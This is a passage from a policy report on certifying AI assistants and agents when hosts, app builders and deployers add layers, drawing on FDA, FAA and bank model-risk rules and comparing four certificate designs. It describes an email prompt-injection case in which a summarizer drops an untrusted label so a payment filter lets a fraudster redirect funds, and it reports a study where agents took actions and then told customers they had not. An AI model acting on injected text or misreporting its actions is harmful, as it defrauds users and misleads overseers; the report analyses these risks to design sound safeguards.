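FDA rules also cover outsiders who change a finished device. Anyone who significantly changes its performance, safety specifications or intended use is a "remanufacturer" and takes on a manufacturer's duties. A company that bought a diagnostic assistant, rewrote its instructions and resold it could plausibly meet this definition, depending on how much the new instructions changed its results.

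The FDA also raised the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That would help with products whose conversations are too varied to test in full, but Lenz says the agency has been reluctant to do this in practice. Formal guidance may be years away. Individual decisions could come sooner, since the first change control plans emerged in 2020, two years before Congress wrote them into law, according to Covington.

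### Aviation: a certificate for the alteration

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate to the company that designed it. Under Part 21 of the US aviation regulations, a later change to the design is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness. All other changes are major.

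An outsider seeking approval for a major design change applies for a *supplemental type certificate*. Companies use these certificates to sell new engines, satellite antennas and conversions from passenger to cargo aircraft. The applicant must show through analysis, inspections and tests that the altered aircraft meets the applicable safety requirements. If the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate practically the whole aircraft again, the applicant needs a new type certificate.

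The certificate holder is then responsible for the alteration. It must report certain dangerous failures to the FAA, supply maintenance instructions, and give written permission to anyone who uses its certificate to alter an aircraft. The original manufacturer remains responsible for its own design but doesn't have to take responsibility for the alteration.

This division of duties is the most useful thing AI regulators could borrow from aviation. Under the EU AI Act, a company that writes a powerful scaffold for someone else's model normally has no duties for the systemic risks the scaffold creates. If the Commission treated the company as a model provider, it would have duties designed for developers. Under a duty modeled on the supplemental certificate, the company would test its scaffold with a named model, be responsible for how the two behave together, and report serious failures, but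 it wouldn't have to document how someone else trained the weights.

An altered aircraft can often keep to the safety requirements that applied when the FAA first certified its design. If the change is significant, though, the parts it affects must generally meet the latest requirements. One sign of a significant change is that the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. The same test would work for a language model. If a developer's safety case assumes that the model can't run code, a scaffold that lets it run code is a significant change, even if the scaffold is a very short program.

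An approved alteration may still not fit the rest of the aircraft. In September 1998, Swissair Flight 111 caught fire and crashed off Nova Scotia, killing all 229 people on board. Outside companies had installed an entertainment system on the aircraft under a supplemental certificate. Canada's Transportation Safety Board found that one of the system's power wires had arced near where the fire most likely started, though it couldn't establish that this wire was the first to fail. It also found that the switch that crews would expect to cut power to the cabin didn't turn off the entertainment system. The board didn't link this second fault to the fire, but it is a typical integration error. Each part worked as designed, but the emergency procedure for one didn't cover the other.

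Supplemental certificates commonly leave the installer to determine whether an alteration is compatible with those already on the aircraft. Errors become more likely as alterations accumulate, because five alterations form ten pairs to check and ten form 45. A business that adds its own filter and document store to an app builder's scaffold has the same problem, usually without a trained installer or a record of what is already there.

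Other features of the aviation system depend on aircraft being physical objects. An alteration takes a workshop days or weeks, a mechanic signs for it, and an inspector can find it later. The rest of the aircraft stays the same until somebody works on it. A prompt edit takes seconds and leaves no trace outside the company's own logs, and the model's developer or host can change the underlying model or its serving settings on the same day. An approval for a scaffold would therefore have to specify the model version and serving settings, and would lapse when either changed.

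### Banking: validation by the bank

Bank supervisors mostly don't approve individual models, apart from some that banks use to calculate the capital they must hold. They expect each bank to validate its models, which means checking whether each one is reliable for its intended use. The US banking agencies revised their guidance on this in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) replaced guidance from 2011 and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

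Under SR 26-2, experts validate a model by examining whether its design and assumptions make sense, comparing its outputs with what later happened, and monitoring it as customers and markets change. A bank generally validates a model before first using it. How often it revalidates the model depends partly on how often and how much the model changes.

The bank also remains responsible for models it buys. It should validate a vendor's product even if the vendor keeps the code and data secret. If the bank or the vendor customizes the product, the bank should document, justify and evaluate the adjustments. For a language model, these adjustments would include a system prompt and a document store.

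But SR 26-2 doesn't apply to language models. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, and the only reason it gives is that they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other kinds of AI remain covered, such as a neural network that estimates the risk of default. For an excluded tool, such as an assistant that tells customers whether a loan can still be canceled, the bank should determine the appropriate controls through its own risk management.

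The stated reason, rapid change, is rather weak because SR 26-2 consists of general principles that would still make sense for a chatbot, such as testing a product for its intended use. Rapid change is a good argument against detailed technical rules. The better reason may be that the document's concepts don't fit. It defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into "quantitative estimates", whereas an assistant produces text and actions. The definition also excludes rule-based software with no such theory behind it, which would probably leave out much of a scaffold's code even without the footnote.

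The exclusion also matters less than it seems, because SR 26-2 isn't enforceable and the agencies won't criticize a bank merely for not following it. They can still act if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law, so a bank whose assistant wrongly refuses loan withdrawals can't use the footnote as a defense.

The agencies may issue more advice. According to the law firm Davis Polk, they promised to ask for information "in the near future" on how banks manage the risks of AI, including generative and agentic AI. On July 9, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described this request as planned.

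The UK has no such exclusion. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its expectations in a 2023 statement, SS1/23. As Huyut notes, it covers AI only to the extent that banks use AI in models generally. Its definition of a model is wider than the American one because the output can be qualitative, so a language model that sorts complaints by urgency could count. Under SS1/23, banks should also consider applying the relevant parts of their controls to complex rule-based methods that aren't models but have a material effect on business decisions. This could include a scaffold's rules for when to process a payment. The same assistant might therefore need validation at a bank in London but fall outside the guidance in New York.

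The principle that users validate a product for their own purposes applies well to inference layers, because only the deploying bank knows which documents and tools the model will use and which customers it will serve. SR 26-2 also has banks consider the combined risk of models that depend on each other, which is relevant when one copy of a model reviews another's actions.

Comparing outputs with later outcomes is harder for an AI assistant than for a model that predicts loan defaults. A bank can check the default model's estimates against whether borrowers repay. It doesn't automatically find out whether an assistant gave the right answer about a withdrawal period, especially if the customer believed it, so it would have to review a sample of conversations and action logs.

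### Changes that arrive every day

Requiring a supplemental certificate or a full validation is reasonable for a change made once every few years, but not for a prompt that a team edits every day. Of the three regimes, the FDA's change control plans come closest to handling such frequent changes, because the regulator approves a test procedure and the manufacturer applies it to each new version. However, applying the procedure this frequently creates two statistical problems.

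The first is the build-up of small changes that Schnurr warns about. Ten edits that each lower sensitivity by three points lower it by 30 in total, so the team has to compare every version with the original device, as in the FDA's patient-monitoring example. Similarly, another manufacturer that seeks clearance by showing that its device is equivalent to one with a plan has to compare it with the version that existed before any planned changes.

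The second problem is luck. Under the 5% standard used above, a version whose true sensitivity is exactly at the floor has a 5% chance of passing. If a team tries 20 such versions with fresh test cases each time, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%$$

The team can correct for this by dividing the 5% among the 20 tests, so that each has a 0.25% chance of passing a version at the floor. The retrained model from the earlier calculation would then need about 1,600 emergencies in its test instead of 555. If the team reused the same cases every day, it would also risk tuning the prompt to those cases.

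The work of testing 1,600 cases depends on how they are scored. In Huyut's simulated bank, a program can check some kinds of conduct from the action log, and such a test could run overnight. If doctors have to read every answer, the manufacturer would do better to test its edits together once a month. A plan could also let the manufacturer release urgent fixes, such as blocking a dangerous answer, after a shorter test and run the full one within days.

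Prompts are easier to control than aircraft in that a company can store every version, compare any two character by character and restore an earlier one within minutes. The FDA's guidance already recommends that manufacturers consider when they would return devices to an earlier version. But a company can restore only the layers it controls. If the developer of a hosted model replaces it and withdraws the old version, restoring the prompt won't bring back the product the company tested. The company would need a contract that keeps the old model available for at least as long as it takes to test the new one.

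## Certifying AI products when third parties add layers

A bank that buys an AI assistant usually can't itself test the developer's model, the host's servers and the app builder's tools. A certificate from an independent assessor could help. The assessor would test the product against published requirements and state which configuration passed and under what conditions. But a certificate for the weights alone would give the bank little information about the assistant, and one that covered every detail of the configuration would no longer apply once someone edited the prompt.

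There are four basic ways to design such a certificate, and real proposals often mix them.

| Certificate | Who applies | What the assessor tests | What voids it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact configuration | Deployer | The finished product | Any change | It lapses constantly, or companies stop reporting changes |
| Range of configurations | Usually the app builder | The limits of the range and a sample from inside it | A change that leaves the range | An untested combination inside the range causes harm |
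| Separate certificates for model and layer | Developer or host for the model, app builder for the layer | Each part, under stated conditions on the other | A broken condition, or the loss of the other certificate | Nobody wrote down a condition that mattered |
| Monitored | Deployer and app builder together | The product before release, then samples of live use | Too many failures, missing logs or a serious incident | Customers suffer before anyone notices |

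### How safe parts can make an unsafe product

Suppose an AI office assistant can read email and pay invoices. Its email tool labels all text from outside the company as untrusted, and a payment filter blocks any change to a supplier's bank details that is based on labeled text, so a fraudster can't redirect payments by emailing a new account number. The business then adds a summarizer to reduce the cost of processing long email threads. The summary correctly includes the fraudster's account number but drops the label, so the filter allows the change and the assistant pays the fraudster.

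A product might combine an email tool that adds labels, a filter that blocks labeled text, and a summarizer that keeps the meaning of the thread. Each part would pass its own test, but the filter works only if the labels reach it, and the summarizer isn't required to preserve them. Adding a second filter wouldn't necessarily help. If two filters each miss 5% of attacks and their errors are independent, only 0.25% of attacks get past both, but if both filters depend on the label, losing it can disable both.

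Experiments have found milder versions of this problem. Gringras's map-reduce scaffold failed to pass the answer options to its workers. In Huyut's simulated bank, agents with the full manual in the prompt correctly handled every case about customers in financial difficulty, but only 84% when they had to search for the manual's rules. The same change reduced the share of transfers screened correctly from 100% to 90%. Even adding eighty ordinary entries of customer history raised the violation rate from 9.6% to 11.1%.

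Permissions can combine in the same way. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) describes one agent that retrieves data, another that prepares a transaction and a third that submits it. Together they can do something that none of them has permission to do alone.

Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, therefore argue that banks should validate the whole application, including its data, design, performance, governance and technical implementation. They draw on their experience validating AI applications for financial institutions but report no measurements. They suggest finding the cause of a failure by rerunning the task with one component fixed or replaced. In the email example, giving the filter the original thread instead of the summary would quickly expose the fault.

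### A certificate for one exact configuration

The experiments on scaffolds support certifying exact configurations. Gringras concludes that testers must examine each configuration and warns against basing a release decision on one combined safety score. Across the four benchmarks, such a score had an estimated reliability of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an uncertainty range of 0 to 0.88.

The deployer would normally apply for the certificate, because only the deployer has the final prompt, documents and connected accounts. The certificate would list these along with the model version, host, numerical precision, decoding settings, scaffold and tools.

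Such a certificate is easy to interpret but hard to keep valid. Schellman, an auditing firm that assesses agents under a standard called AIUC-1, says a typical assessment takes four to eight weeks. A repeat could be faster, since those weeks include time to fix problems, but a product that changes every month would still spend much of the year without a valid certificate. Its maker would be tempted to postpone security fixes or leave small changes unreported. The deployer may also not know that its certificate has lapsed, for instance if the host lowers the model's numerical precision without telling anyone.

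This design is best for products that rarely change and can do serious damage. For example, a hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own servers could keep every layer unchanged between assessments.

### A certificate for a range of configurations

A range certificate allows changes within declared limits. A customer-service agent might use either of two model versions, take up to 20 steps per task and refund up to €100. The assessor would test the most permissive settings and a sample of others.

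Hsu and colleagues propose something similar for banks, which they call an Agent Reliability Profile. (Hsu is a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks.) Each profile states four things:

- how much the agent does without a person's approval
- the setting it works in, such as a particular kind of fraud alert
- the kinds of action it may and may not take
- the controls that contain it

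One example is a coding agent that may read code, run tests and propose changes, while a person approves every merge into the protected code. Its profile lasts at most one month, and a material change to the model, tools or controls ends it sooner. In general, a profile becomes void if the agent gains a more consequential kind of action, loses a critical control, or gets a new model or scaffold that could alter the tested behavior. Other changes may need only a partial retest, or none. The range therefore concerns the agent's permitted actions more than its components.

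Staff can take an agent outside its certified range without changing any software. If they approve nearly everything it proposes without looking, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest. Testers can check for this by inserting incorrect proposals and counting how many the staff reject. The software blocks any that staff approve before they take effect.

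Ranges work well for permissions because software can enforce them. If the payment system rejects every refund above €100, no prompt can make the agent pay out more in a single refund, so the assessor mainly has to test the block. The assessor can also test the largest permitted inference budget. But prompts have no equivalent maximum to test, because nobody can identify the most extreme wording within a range. In Gringras's experiments, changing only the review instructions changed scores substantially.

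### Separate certificates for the model and the layer

The developer or host could instead certify the model as served, while the app builder certifies its scaffold and tools. Each certificate would set conditions for the other part. The model's certificate might apply only if untrusted text keeps its labels and the model can't run code. The certificate for the scaffold and tools might require a model that has passed a particular test of tool use. This arrangement resembles a supplemental certificate for an altered aircraft.

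With four models, five scaffolds and three tool sets, assessors would issue 12 certificates instead of one for each of 60 combinations. But this saves work only if the conditions cover everything that matters, and in the email example nobody had thought to include the condition that mattered. Each combination still needs at least a short test of the assembled product before a company uses it.

Hsu and colleagues describe a version of this for platforms on which companies build many agents. BNY, a bank, reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on its platform. The platform would have its own profile, which limits what any agent built there can do, and each agent's profile would refer to the platform's. If an independent assessor had verified the platform, the bank could produce the profiles of low-risk agents mostly from its own records.

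When the platform's profile becomes void, the profiles of all its agents become void too. This is sensible because the agents' safety depended on the platform, but one fault could suspend thousands of agents on the same day. The platform's profile also covers only containment, so an agent could stay within every limit and still give customers bad advice.

Auditors have also started to divide their work by role. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) is for organizations that use AI services, and the Alliance has separate guidelines for model providers. This makes it clearer who is responsible for which control. But even if the provider and the customer both pass their audits, somebody still has to test their parts of the product together.

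### A certificate that depends on monitoring

A monitored certificate stays valid only while live results remain within agreed limits. The product passes a test before release, and the assessor then receives regular samples of its actions. The deployer has to take part because it usually holds the logs.

The closest existing scheme is AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that certifies and insures AI agents. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, includes the standard's text. The standard requires outside experts to test an agent at least every three months for harmful answers, invented facts and unauthorized tool use, with a reassessment every year.

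Companies must also decide which changes need approval from a named person on their own staff. AIUC's examples include choosing a new model, significantly editing the system prompt, adding or removing a filter, and any change that moves test results by 10%. That threshold is high, since a drop from 90% to 82% of cases handled correctly would nearly double the failures without reaching it.

In its advice to the board, AIUC recommends a targeted reassessment after a material change if the company can show that the rest of the product is unaffected. Its list of material changes covers almost every inference layer, from prompts and document sources to permissions, memory and hosting. AIUC also wants banks to rely on records of tool calls and approvals instead of the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect how the model reached its answer. This fits Huyut's finding that agents sometimes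 took an action and then told the customer they hadn't.

AIUC-1 is weaker on the most serious risks. For cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, its main recommended evidence is the model developer's own test results. If an app builder's scaffold makes the model much better at hacking, those results may not show it.

Zeltser also criticizes the business model in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, pointing out that the vendor decides which agent to certify and chooses the auditor. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate makes possible. Zeltser compares this to credit-rating agencies, which collected fees from the companies they rated and issued inflated ratings that contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

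AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. This gives them an incentive to be strict about insured losses, but less incentive to be strict about harm to people who never make a claim. AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assessors can create "correlated false confidence".

According to Zeltser, the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so buyers should also ask for the latest quarterly results. Under a fully monitored design, a bad quarterly result would suspend the certificate.

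Even good monitoring takes time to find rare faults. Suppose an update causes a serious error in one conversation in 1,000, and the bank checks 100 of its 10,000 daily conversations. The bank will take about ten days on average to find the first case, and by then the error will have affected about 100 customers. Monitoring is therefore a poor substitute for testing before release when the agent can do something irreversible.

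### Agent standards from NIST and Europe

Hsu and colleagues found no published standard for describing, in a form outsiders can test, what a deployed agent may do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and Hsu and colleagues list its priorities as security evaluations, agent identity and interoperability. Work on identity would help with all four designs. A payment service could check which agent is calling, on whose authority, and whether it is the one an assessor tested, though a verified identity doesn't show that the agent behaves well.

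The standard that European countries have adopted so far, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for how an organization manages AI (SIST's *Information technology*, 2026, is the Slovenian edition of the European version). A company can meet these requirements and still sell two agents that behave quite differently. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) governs the bodies that certify organizations against ISO/IEC 42001. It covers surveillance, renewal, suspension and withdrawal, and an agent certificate would need similar procedures.

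### What the tests would cost

In the example with 60 configurations, suppose one handles 90% of cases correctly, and the assessor wants an 80% chance of noticing if another handles only 88%, using the usual 5% significance level. The number of cases needed for each configuration is roughly

$$n\approx7.85\times\frac{v}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference to detect, $v$ measures how much chance affects the comparison, and 7.85 follows from the 80% power and 5% significance level. If each configuration gets its own random sample of cases, $v=0.90\times0.10+0.88\times0.12\approx0.196$. With $\delta=0.02$, this gives about 3,840 cases per configuration and 230,400 runs for all 60. At five minutes per run, one person would need about ten working years to check them all.

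Running the *same* cases on both configurations takes far fewer cases. Cases that both get right or both get wrong don't contribute to the difference, so $v$ becomes the share of cases on which the two disagree. When Huyut added a reviewer, the presence or absence of a violation changed in 28 of 624 pairs, or 4.5%. With $v=0.045$, the assessor needs only about 880 cases.

The assessor can also test fewer combinations. A well-chosen set of 20 configurations includes every pairing of model and scaffold, model and tool set, and scaffold and tool set. This should reveal a fault that appears whenever a certain scaffold is used with a certain tool, but it can miss one that also depends on the model.

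| Test plan | Configurations | Cases for each | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All combinations, separate samples | 60 | 3,840 | 230,400 |
| All combinations, same cases | 60 | 880 | 52,800 |
| Every pairing of two parts, same cases | 20 | 880 | 17,600 |

These figures are on the optimistic side. Huyut set the temperature to zero, and random decoding would make two configurations disagree more often. Rewordings of one situation also don't count as independent cases. If an assessor writes four versions of every situation and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the 3,840 cases become

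$$3{,}840\times(1+3\times0.5)=9{,}600$$

The $3/n$ bound from the GPT-6 Astra example applies to rare but serious failures. If an agent makes no forbidden payment in 300 independent trials, its failure rate could still be about 1%, which would mean about 10,000 forbidden payments in a million conversations. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure for each configuration, so having the software block the payment is often less work.

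After certification, companies can reduce testing most by giving the full test only to risky changes. If an app builder makes 50 changes a year, testing each one on 880 cases would take 44,000 runs. If eight of the changes affect tools, permissions or safeguards, testing only those would take 7,040. Payzun and colleagues recommend such targeted tests, using cases the product handled correctly before, known failures and high-risk situations. But they would also test every change to a prompt template, which is wise given how much wording can matter. The builder could give the remaining changes a short test and pick a few at random for the full one, to check that it hasn't misjudged their risk.

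### One supply chain under the four designs

Suppose a developer publishes a model with 16-bit weights. A host serves it at 8 bits to save money. An app builder adds tools for looking up accounts and refunding fees, and a bank adds "be generous to loyal customers" to the prompt. The assistant then starts refunding fees that the bank's rules don't allow.

Current law doesn't divide responsibility in the ways below, but contracts or new rules could. In each case, the bank should remain answerable to its customers. AIUC likewise says that outside assurance doesn't transfer a financial institution's accountability. The last column shows who should ultimately bear the loss.

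| Certificate | Who tests | Who notifies whom | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact configuration | The bank has the finished product retested after the change of precision, the new tools and the prompt edit | Developer, host and app builder tell the bank about every change | The bank, unless a supplier hid a change |
| Range | The app builder has both precisions, the tools at their highest limits and a sample of prompts tested | The host and the bank tell the app builder before they leave the range | The app builder inside the range; outside it, whoever left it |
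| Separate certificates | The developer has the original model tested, the host its 8-bit copy and the app builder its tools; the bank tests the assembled product | Each company tells those whose certificates depend on its own | Whoever broke a condition; otherwise the app builder, which chose and connected the parts |
| Monitored | The app builder and the bank test before release, then check samples of refunds | Developer and host report changes to the bank; the bank reports failures to the assessor and the app builder | The company whose change caused the failure; the bank for losses after a warning it ignored |

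If the host and the bank have kept their old versions, investigators could look for the cause by varying the precision and the prompt separately, as with the model and the prompt in the AlienChat example. If the combination caused the harm, the contracts need a rule for sharing the loss.

Notification is probably the weakest point in practice. The developer of an open-weight model may not know that the host exists, and the host may not know about the bank. AIUC-1 treats a written division of security duties between platform and deployer as optional, but it should be required for a chain of four companies.

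In this example, combining designs would work better than using any single one. Since the host serves many app builders, it makes sense to certify its 8-bit version once, for instance by showing that the outputs match a trusted copy's closely enough. The app builder could hold a range certificate for the product, with the bank's refund rules enforced in software. The bank could then edit the prompt freely within that range and monitor the results. The prompt edit might still have made the assistant annoying or unfair, but it couldn't have caused the improper refunds.

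### Whether certification would favor large firms and freeze products

Certification has fixed costs, which take a larger share of revenue from small companies. A hypothetical $50,000 assessment would consume 5% of annual revenue for a company that earns $1 million and 0.005% for one that earns $1 billion. A large developer that runs its own servers and writes its own scaffold can certify everything together, while a small app builder needs information from a model developer and a host that have little reason to provide it.

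Shared certificates would remove some of this disadvantage. If the platform or host has already passed an independent assessment, the small company only has to test what it adds. Hsu and colleagues also suggest that shared benchmarks could help banks that lack the resources to evaluate agents themselves. But relying on a platform's certificate makes a small company more dependent on that platform, which could charge for the certificate or favor its own agents. A regulator that made such certificates compulsory would probably have to require platforms to offer them on equal terms.

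Requirements can also vary with the risk. Hsu and colleagues describe three levels of evidence: at the lowest, the company compiles its own documents and settings; at the next, it runs tests itself; and at the highest, an independent assessor runs them. An agent that drafts internal notes could stay at the lowest level, while one that moves money would need the highest. Small companies are also at a disadvantage when there is no certification, because every cautious buyer then has to investigate each vendor separately, and many will choose a name they know.

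The worry about freezing products is justified for exact-configuration certificates. If every change means weeks of delay, companies will keep old models and postpone repairs. The other designs let companies make more changes without delay, especially if urgent fixes can go out before the full test, as a medical device's change plan could allow. They still slow the addition of new powers, such as letting an agent move money for the first time. A delay of a few weeks seems reasonable for that, and few products need such powers every month.

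Certification could also make the tests harder to update. Once a company has paid to pass one set of cases, it has a reason to resist new ones and to tune its prompts to the old ones. Hsu and colleagues propose using hidden cases that change regularly for comparisons between institutions, and any lasting certificate probably needs the same. They also ask whether agents will develop so fast that their approach becomes obsolete. A list of approved scaffolds would soon be out of date, but limits on what an agent can pay, delete or send would still make sense after the model and scaffold had changed.
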